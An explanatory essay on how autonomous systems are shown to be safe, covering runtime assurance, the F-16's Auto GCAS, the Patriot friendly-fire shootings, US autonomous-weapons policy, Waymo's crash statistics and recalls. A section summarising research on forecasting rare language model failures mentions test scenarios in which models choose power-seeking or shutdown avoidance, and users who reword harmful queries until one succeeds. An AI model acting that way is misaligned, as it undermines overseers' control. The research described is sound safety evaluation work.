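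In 2017 the standards body ASTM International published F3269, a standard for designs of this kind in unmanned aircraft, and in 2021 it broadened the standard to aircraft systems in general. F3269 describes how to surround a complex function with a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions, all of which need stronger evidence than the function they guard. Designers who follow the standard still need to test the complex function. Hobbs and colleagues likewise regard runtime assurance as extra protection, not a substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

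### Automatic recovery in the F-16

In the F-16, the pilot is the controller that needs monitoring. Pilots can faint during hard turns, and they also fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or concentrating on a target. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard. It compares this escape path with a stored map of the terrain, plus a margin. When the path is about to touch the margin, the system takes control and performs the manoeuvre.

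Hobbs and colleagues describe how the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. The student fainted in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed three times for him to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

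The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from the F-16's manufacturer Lockheed Martin, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, probably because it includes a later case. The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98% of these crashes, though that figure is an estimate. The saves are unusually good evidence because an aircraft diving with an unconscious pilot would almost certainly have crashed without the system.

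Pilots would not have accepted a system that kept interrupting them. Fighter pilots fly low and dive steeply on purpose, and an unwanted pull-up during an attack could be dangerous. The designers therefore ranked doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for much of the US fighter fleet, requires the system to activate only when a ground collision would otherwise follow. Flight tests suggested that pilots regard a recovery as justified if it starts within about 1.5 seconds of the last possible moment. At 400 knots, an aircraft covers about 300 metres in that time. The designers could wait so long because they know the F-16's performance very precisely and because the terrain is mapped and does not move.

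### Learned controllers in the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is an F-16 that the US Air Force modified to fly under experimental software. The Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used it to test neural networks that had learned air combat in simulation. Between December 2022 and September 2023, they made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In the last of these flights, the networks flew the X-62A in mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour.

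An airliner's flight software could not be changed at that rate. It was possible here because the networks worked within fixed limits. If the aircraft exceeds a preset limit, a protective layer disconnects the experimental software and returns control to the pilots on board. The controllers also had to follow human pilots' training rules, such as those on minimum distance and altitude. DARPA reported that the safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights.

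This is encouraging, but 21 flights are far too few to show how often rare failures occur. Because there were no takeovers, the dogfights also did not test the takeover itself. Confidence in the takeover has to come from the aircraft's long earlier service as a flying simulator, during which pilots and engineers tested the disconnection separately. By early 2025, the Air Force was planning to fit the X-62A with a modern radar for experiments in combat beyond visual range. In such combat, a controller must also identify distant radar contacts, and limits on height or distance do not guard against misidentification.

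### When no fallback is safe

Every design so far relies on an action that is safe enough to take whenever there is doubt, such as braking in a car or climbing in an F-16. But "safe" usually means safe for the vehicle. An ambulance that parks whenever it is uncertain may avoid a collision but let its patient die. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most work on runtime assurance concentrates on avoiding collisions and staying within the drivable area, and it proposes also checking whether a command leaves enough time or energy to finish the journey.

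This problem is extreme in air defence. A battery that fires at a friendly aircraft kills the crew, but if it holds fire against a missile, the missile may kill the people the battery is there to protect. Waiting helps only while there is time to learn more, after which it amounts to deciding to hold fire.

This choice arose with the Patriot, a US air-defence system, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its computer classifies objects on its radar by features such as speed, height and flight path. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires at qualifying targets unless someone stops it.

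On 23 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both men on board. The computer had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British inquiry found that the criteria for this class were too broad, because they covered many types of missile instead of only those Iraq was likely to have. The battery's electronic request for identification went unanswered, probably because of a fault in the Tornado's equipment. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew could not easily consult the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

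A day later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16. The pilot fired a missile at the radar, damaging it but killing no one.

On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Paul Scharre reconstructs the event in his book *Army of None* (2018). The operators' screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Since the Tornado's loss, commanders had kept the launchers on standby so that the system could not fire by itself. The officer in charge ordered the launchers made ready but did not order an attack. But the computer was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, and the interceptors hit White's aircraft. The order was meant only to prepare for a decision, but it took the battery out of standby, which had been its safe state.

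### Rare enemies among many friends

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on the Patriot's performance in 2005. The batteries had engaged nine ballistic missiles, all successfully according to the board, in a campaign in which friendly aircraft made about 41,000 flights. The Patriot's designers had built its automation for heavy missile attacks, where hesitation leads to deaths, and the board considered it poorly suited to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

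At this ratio, even a low error rate can make most missile reports false. Suppose the software recognises every real missile and mistakes one friendly flight in a thousand for a missile. Over the campaign it would report 41 false missiles and nine real ones, so 82% of its missile reports would be about friendly aircraft. A test with equal numbers of missiles and aircraft would not reveal this problem, because nearly every missile report would be correct.

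A low chance that a report is real does not mean the crew should ignore it. Suppose a missile that gets through would kill 20 people, a friendly aircraft carries two, and interceptors always hit. If the report has an 18% chance of being real, holding fire would kill an average of 3.6 people and firing would kill 1.64. A crew that only counted lives would fire, and would usually be shooting at its own side. A better decision rule cannot make either choice safe. Better evidence before the minute is up would help, and it could come from working identification equipment, narrower missile classes or a link to other radars.

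### People as monitors

Leaving the decision to a human, the obvious remedy, did not prevent the first Patriot shooting. The British inquiry noted that crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the incidents for the US Army, argued that the crews had in effect handed their responsibility to the computer. He also noted that the Army had not fixed classification problems found in earlier tests.

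An operator who supervises an automatic weapon does the monitor's job in the Simplex design, which requires speed, constant attention and an independent view of the situation. People often lack all three. In the braking example, a person who takes two seconds to notice and react would have to intervene at 101.6 m, almost twice the distance that the half-second monitor needs. The Patriot crew had a full minute, but most of their evidence came from the same system whose output they were supposed to check.

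Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions*, suggest looking for such problems before building the system. They list every point at which a person and a machine exchange information and ask how each exchange could fail. In their hypothetical example, an assistant that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers might change its advice too often, or give advice that takes too long to understand. Controllers under pressure could then accept the advice without understanding it (misuse) or stop looking at it (disuse). The Tornado shooting resembles misuse. Training the crew to be more sceptical might have prevented it, but a crew that distrusts every alarm will eventually ignore a real missile.

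*The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) draws on a body of work holding that the mere presence of a person, or a formal right of veto, does not amount to meaningful control. The problem is growing as AI does more of the work of finding targets. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI could select targets faster than people can check them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

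People can do more good before an engagement begins, when they have time to decide where the system may fire, at what classes of target and in which mode. In the April shooting, the decision to leave the computer in automatic mode mattered more than anything an operator could have done in the seconds after the launchers became ready.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

US rules leave room for control of that kind. The Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot.

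Its broad testing rules require developers to verify the hardware and software and to test the weapon in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt. The tests should give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected and that failures are unlikely and limited in their consequences. The weapon must also complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or ask an operator before continuing. This is a fallback in the Simplex sense. It is sensible for a weapon hunting for targets, but for a battery under missile attack, ending the engagement may lead to more deaths than continuing it.

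Unlike the aviation rules, the directive sets no maximum failure rate. It assigns a senior official to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability but sets none itself. Its main safeguard is a review by three senior officials before development begins and another before the weapon enters service. The weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially beyond what the officials approved.

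Some weapons are exempt from this review, including those that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they fire at objects such as incoming missiles and drones, not at people. A Patriot battery in automatic mode seems to qualify. The review would not slow any launch, since it takes place years earlier, though the exemption is understandable given how little time there is to respond to a missile in flight. The testing requirements still apply to these weapons.

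### The argument over a new version

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that to keep up with advances in AI, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with concerns that a rapid revision could shorten testing or reduce human judgement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that weaker safeguards and reviews risk friendly fire and civilian harm. The Patriot incidents support his concern about testing, but they give less support to the idea that an operator's judgement will catch what the tests miss.

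Supporters of faster deployment point to the risks of delay. In a November 2026 memo, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction". He also wrote that protection against drones "will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The memo covers permission to use equipment, not decisions to fire individual shots. Doing nothing does carry a risk, and an approval process can easily hide it. But an office that records only this risk will have a one-sided record. It would also need to count the friendly aircraft its weapons nearly hit.

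Others would keep the directive and fix parts of it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recommends tighter definitions, because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably. Breaking Defense reports that Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, thinks 90 days is enough for modest changes but not for a sweeping rewrite. CSIS, a Washington think tank, would extend the rules to the software that links sensors, analysis and weapons. This would help because an operator who approves a strike may be relying on a mistake that such software made several steps earlier.

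Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, wants people to keep the final decision in ground combat. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), he recalls authorising fire in 2009 after radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. The shots wounded two of his own men. He thinks AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions but should not have made the decision. His case also shows that a careful officer with several sources of information can make the wrong decision. Ramos considers autonomous weapons more suitable for the air, where he expects targets to be easy to tell apart. The Patriot's record in 2003 is evidence against that, at least where friendly and enemy aircraft share airspace.

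Congress has begun to write parts of the policy into law. Its *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the defence secretary to report waivers of the directive's requirements. In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a draft that would legally require "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

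A law alone would not provide people to do the checking. By February 2026, the Pentagon office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). A congressional watchdog also found that the Pentagon's AI projects, some of which are weapons, do not always follow its guidelines closely (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

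## What Waymo's mileage shows about rare failures

The software that drives a robotaxi is too complex for formal verification, and a backup system that brakes cannot prevent every crash. Much of the evidence for a robotaxi's safety therefore comes from counting crashes over many miles. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, is the only US robotaxi operator that publishes its driverless mileage. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is enough to show that they are involved in far fewer injuries per mile than human drivers, but not yet enough to compare death rates.

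### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. A tester who has seen no failures can reject, with 95% confidence, any *p* that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely. The boundary lies where e^(−*pn*) = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *pn* = 2.996, so the upper bound is

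*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. A thousand clean trials, for example, leave room for a failure rate of 0.3%.

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), applied this reasoning to cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. For aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, the rule requires three billion failure-free hours, which is about 342,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 342 years for a thousand.

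Even a good system can easily fail such a test. A car exactly as safe as a human driver has a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. The chance is 22% for a car twice as safe and 55% for one five times as safe. After one death, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74 and the requirement rises to 435 million miles. After two deaths, the figures are 6.30 and 578 million miles.

Small improvements are much harder to demonstrate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if a car's true death rate were 20% below the human rate, a company would need over 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing that the car was safer. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so testers can learn about them far sooner. For injuries, the equivalent of the 275 million miles is 3.9 million.

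### Prior evidence

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli looked for ways to reduce the testing time. One was to extrapolate from the fall in the failure rate as programmers fix faults, but the rarest faults still take too long to appear. Another was to have several teams write the same program and take a vote among the outputs. That would work if the versions failed independently, but different programmers often make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Proving independence to the precision required would take as much testing as measuring the reliability directly.

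Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. For someone with no prior view of the failure rate, a system that has run for *t* hours without failing has a *t*/(*t* + *s*) probability of running for another *s* hours without failing. After a year without failure, the chance of a second such year is therefore only 50%.

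Engineers usually have some belief about the failure rate before testing, and a Bayesian calculation lets them use it. They express the belief as a probability distribution and update it with the test results. If the initial belief is equivalent to *b* hours of failure-free operation, then *n* further failure-free hours reduce the upper bound to about 3/(*b* + *n*). The evidence for *b* might be the record of a similar system, a careful development process or a proof that rules out some kinds of failure.

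The difficulty is that *b* must be very large. An engineer who claims a rate of one failure per billion hours after 10,000 hours of testing is relying on prior belief for almost all of the three billion hours required. Testing also removes doubt slowly. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a controller meets the target but think there is a 10% chance that it fails once in ten million hours. Ten million hours without a failure, which is over a thousand years of operation, would only reduce that 10% to about 4%. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anything known about how a program was written could justify such strong beliefs.

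### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Car crashes are common enough that counting them works much better. Waymo regularly compares the crashes it reports to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance. The estimate uses police-reported crashes and traffic data from the counties where Waymo operates. It covers only passenger vehicles on surface streets and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. The comparison includes every crash in these categories involving contact with a moving or stopped Waymo car, except those in parking spaces, regardless of who was at fault.

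| Crashes through June 2026 | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
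| Injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury, rear-end collision | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

The counts in the first three rows are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals are calculated from those counts, assuming that crashes are independent and the human estimate is exact. They show that chance alone cannot explain the results, but they do not account for bias in the comparison.

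The reduction is smallest for rear-end collisions, where a careful driver can do little about the car behind. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found supporting evidence in federal reports from all US operators for 2021 to 2024, about four-fifths of them from Waymo. In the more severe rear-end crashes, other vehicles ran into driverless cars about eight times as often as driverless cars ran into other vehicles. For human drivers, the ratio is one to one. This comparison does not use mileage, so it does not depend on Waymo's estimate of human crash rates.

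Results for single cities warrant more caution. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for both Los Angeles and Atlanta because it had none in either city. In Los Angeles, where Waymo had driven 67.1 million miles, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.045 crashes per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta, where it had driven only 8.6 million miles, the upper bound is 0.35. That is above the human rate of 0.22, so the Atlanta result is compatible with no improvement.

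### Whether Waymo can judge deaths

Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes, and it does not report them separately. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a paper by Scanlon, Kusano and other Waymo researchers, puts the US rate for 2024 at 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, about three deaths would be expected in Waymo's 271.3 million miles. If none of Waymo's crashes had been fatal, the upper bound on its rate would be 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, barely below the national figure. A single fatal crash, even one that another driver caused, would raise the bound to 1.7. The national figure is also a poor benchmark because it includes freeways and country roads.

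Waymo is now accumulating miles quickly. In October 2025, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened an investigation into that incident, put Waymo's pace at about two million miles a week. At that pace, 275 million miles would take over two and a half years. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles through March 2026, and the total grew by about 51 million in the next three months. At that newer pace of roughly 3.9 million miles a week, 275 million miles would take about 16 months.

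How soon Waymo can show a reduction in deaths depends mostly on how large the reduction is. If its cars cut deaths by 80%, about as much as they cut injuries, 578 million miles would give an 87% chance of showing that they have a lower death rate than human drivers had in 2013. Waymo would reach that total around the end of 2027. If its cars cut deaths by only 20%, Waymo would need 11 billion miles, which would take more than 50 years at the present pace.

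Until then, the injury figures give some evidence about deaths, but fatal crashes may have different causes from those that only injure people. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they come from the developer's own simulator, and reconstructions of human crashes cannot include crashes caused by mistakes that only software makes.

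### Criticism of the benchmark

The best independent check is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers. Its researchers removed duplicates and incidents that did not count as crashes on public roads, then kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles through 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the human rate as 4.06 per million miles. IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

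The IIHS results vary by city. Police-reportable crashes were 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes for San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different years and kinds of crash, so they can both be right, but quoting either as the amount by which Waymo is "safer" would be a mistake.

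Underreporting is a problem for any such comparison. IIHS estimates that human drivers fail to report about half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries, while companies have strong legal reasons to report theirs. Waymo therefore raises the injury rate it uses for human drivers, assuming that 32% of their injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the 82% reduction it reports would be about 74%. Waymo acknowledges that the national estimate may not fit each city. It doesn't correct the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat better than they are.

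Waymo's crashes are less likely to injure someone partly because many of the cars are empty. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Jang found that 28% of the more severe driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of similar human crashes. The figure was 44% for driverless cars with people in them, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human crashes.

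Waymo answers that its figures include injuries to people outside its cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. The second point is persuasive because the reduction in airbag crashes is as large as the reduction in injuries. Empty cars inflate the benefit but do not account for all of it. Even if every injury crash is attributed to the half of the miles driven with passengers, the injury-crash rate rises only to about 1.3 per million miles, roughly 65% below the human rate.

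Critics can also object that "human drivers" include drunk drivers and people in old cars without modern safety features. Waymo replies that its cars would replace these drivers too. It also cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re in which Waymo's injury claims over 25 million miles were 90% lower than those for cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and 92% lower than those for all cars. No public data allow the same comparison with sober drivers or professional taxi drivers, who would be harder to beat.

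Other gaps concern where and when the cars drive. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) note that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Waymo adds that its cities get little snow and that the benchmark does not adjust for time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night. These gaps do not undermine the comparison for the streets it covers, but the result does not apply to a motorway in winter.

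Most of what outsiders know about the crashes also comes from the operators. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the self-driving car had hit the other vehicle. When Jang had a language model read the operators' written descriptions, it identified only 7 of these, so Jang used the contact points instead. IIHS wants the federal reporting system to improve before fleets grow much larger, and according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), it recommends that every company disclose its mileage. Waymo supports fuller reporting. At present, nobody can repeat these calculations for Waymo's competitors.

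### What a software update does to the count

The rule of three assumes that the failure rate stays the same throughout the test. Waymo keeps changing its software, and its 271.3 million miles include driving on every release since the driverless service began. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts three main software versions in Waymo's crash reports from June 2025 to April 2026. The paper estimates that Waymo drove about 116 million miles in four cities during that period.

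That is an average of 39 million miles per version. Even if a version had no fatal crashes over that distance, the upper bound on its fatal crash rate would be 7.7 per 100 million miles, more than six times the national death rate. Splitting the mileage by version weakens the evidence on injuries much less. At Waymo's overall rate, a version would have about 26 injury crashes in 39 million miles, compared with about 147 for human drivers.

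A new version usually keeps most of the old one's abilities, so starting again from zero miles with each release would be too strict. A Bayesian analyst could count each old mile as a fraction *w* of a new one. With *w* = 0.5, 271 million old miles and 10 million new ones count as about 146 million new miles. Engineers cannot calculate *w* from the mileage, so they have to judge how much the update changed, which is hard to do for a retrained neural network.

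Waymo defends combining the releases by saying that smaller groups would weaken the statistics, and it notes that researchers evaluate other safety technologies the same way. Combining them is reasonable for measuring the fleet's effect on road safety so far, but it is a poor way to detect a bad update. If a new release doubled the crash rate, 10 million miles with it would raise the average over the whole record by less than 4%. For new releases, Waymo relies on tests before deployment and on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its stated use. Mileage after deployment then shows whether that process has worked.

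### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Developers of language models have the same problem on a larger scale. They typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, but users then send billions a day. Even if a thousand test answers are all harmless, the rule of three means that there could still be 300 harmful ones in the next 100,000.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more out of each test by measuring how close a query came to causing a failure. Because a model's answers vary, a query that it refuses once may succeed on the thousandth attempt. The researchers call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. Their method works as follows:

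1. Estimate this probability for every test query, either by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful answer.
2. Take the ten queries with the highest probabilities.
3. Fit a curve to how the highest probability grows with the number of queries.
4. Extend the curve to the number of queries expected in use.

The curve comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events. If *Q*(*n*) is the probability that only one query in *n* exceeds, the method assumes that for large *n*

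−ln *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

where *C* and *k* are constants that the researchers estimate from the ten queries. Suppose the worst query in a hundred succeeds 0.1% of the time and the worst in a thousand 1% of the time. Then −ln *Q* has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase, the worst query in 10,000 will succeed about 5% of the time and the worst in 100,000 about 13%.

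Many queries that each carry a small risk can together be as dangerous as one high-risk query. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast this combined risk.

The tests used Claude models from 2024 and up to 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, the method forecast the probability for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

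Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but misses other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers and looked for a key word. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether at least one query would succeed more than half the time. They also had models choose actions in multiple-choice scenarios, some of which involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown. When no test prompt had made the unwanted choice likely, the forecast of its highest probability was off by an average of 14 percentage points. A model may also act differently as an agent than it does in a multiple-choice test.

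Forecasts like these are useful as warnings, but they don't provide a bound, as the rule of three does. They depend on the curve keeping its shape beyond the data, and it is fitted to only ten queries. The largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold, while going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones requires a millionfold extrapolation.

The method also assumes that queries in deployment resemble those in the test. That assumption is fairly safe for a robotaxi that stays on the same streets, but people who want harmful answers change their queries until one works. Jones and colleagues suggest also applying the method to deployment queries, where developers could treat a rise in the highest elicitation probability as a warning before a failure occurs.

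## Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026

Waymo's crash record combines all of its driving, so a failure mode that is rare or has not yet hurt anyone may not show up in it. The company's recall filings describe such failure modes one at a time. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to NHTSA, along with the number of vehicles affected and the remedy. Waymo owns the cars it recalls and deals with defects by changing the software or restricting where and when the cars drive, so a recall need not bring a car into a garage.

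| Recall | What the cars did | Vehicles | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25E084, December 2025 | Moved off from a stopped school bus | 3,067 | New software in all cars by 17 November 2025 |
| 26E026, May 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for floodwater on faster roads | 3,791 | Limits on where and when the cars drive, with a final remedy still in development at the time of filing |
| 26E035, June 2026 | Drove into freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Limits on freeway driving, then new software |
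| 26E086, November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept going | 4,488 | No freeway driving while Waymo works on a remedy |

### School buses and feature interaction

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into a Waymo car that had driven around a stopped school bus in Atlanta, close to children who were getting off. Given the fleet's mileage, the regulator thought other Waymo cars had probably done something similar.

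They had. Waymo explained the cause two months later in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The failure happened in four steps:

1. The car slowed or stopped for the bus, as it should.
2. The software predicted what the vehicles around it were about to do.
3. From those predictions, it wrongly concluded that the car was in the way of the school bus or of another priority vehicle, such as a public bus.
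4. A feature meant to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles then moved it forward, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

This feature had been in the software for some time without causing trouble. The behaviour began with the release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users will do.

Engineers call this a feature interaction, which occurs when functions that are reasonable on their own produce unwanted behaviour together. Such interactions are hard to find because there are so many combinations to check. A system with 50 features has 1,225 pairs of features and 19,600 groups of three. This one involved at least three functions: the rule for stopping at school buses, the feature for clearing the way and the new prediction method.

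The case is also a regression, in which an update breaks something that used to work. The usual protection is to test every new version on situations that the old one handled correctly. Such tests catch a fault like this only if they include a stopped school bus and the surrounding traffic that leads to the wrong prediction. A new prediction method can be more accurate on average and still make a harmful mistake in a situation that the old method handled correctly.

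Waymo's filing gives the following dates:

- **22 September 2025:** In the first known case, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo's own monitoring found it.
- **October:** Engineers looked into a rise in such events and identified the cause.
- **30 October:** A safety committee approved a software change outside the normal release schedule.
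- **5–17 November:** Waymo installed the change in stages.
- **2 December:** The company's safety board decided on a recall, after reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.
- **10 December:** Waymo filed the recall.

The new software prioritises staying stopped for a school bus over moving out of the way. Waymo knew of no collisions linked to the defect, but it knew of 12 citations, all for events between 25 September and 14 November.

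The safety engineer Philip Koopman argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if Waymo's cars had always passed stopped school buses, the company should have noticed earlier. If the behaviour was new, he argues, Waymo's earlier miles came from different software and did not predict it. Waymo reported in its filing that the behaviour was new, so the cause was a bad update, the kind of failure that mileage combined across software versions is poor at detecting.

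### Remote assistance in Austin

The problem continued after the recall. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them, has examined a case from Austin, Texas, that happened two months after Waymo finished installing the fix. The case involved remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives a driverless car information or advice but the software still does the driving.

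The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account of an incident on the morning of 12 January 2026, when an empty Waymo car approached a school bus that had stopped on the other side of an undivided road to pick up children. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed, and then a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove on past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none of them crashed.

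The January incident had the same result as the September one, but the failure mode was different. In September, the software overrode its own correct decision to stop. In January, the car stopped and waited, but a person gave it false information. Correcting the software's order of priorities does not prevent that kind of human error.

A hypothetical calculation shows how far such an answer can be relied on. Suppose the car estimates a 90% chance that the bus has active signals, and remote assistants answer wrongly 2% of the time. In 1,000 encounters like this, 900 buses have active signals, and assistants wrongly answer "No" for 18 of them. They correctly answer "No" for 98 of the other 100. If the car moves off after every "No", it does so 116 times, and in 18 of those, or about 16%, it passes a bus that is loading children. A second "No" from another assistant would reduce that to about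 0.4% if the two made their mistakes independently, but two people looking at the same unclear video may make the same mistake. Asking twice also takes more staff, and waiting another half minute behind a bus does little harm compared with a wrong answer.

### Whether the school bus fix worked

The Austin school district doubted the fix from the start. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of these may have involved cars that had not yet received the update. Waymo believed that its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers do, while Koopman roughly estimates that their record was perhaps ten times worse. Settling this would require counting how many stopped buses the cars met and how many they passed, and doing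 the same for human drivers.

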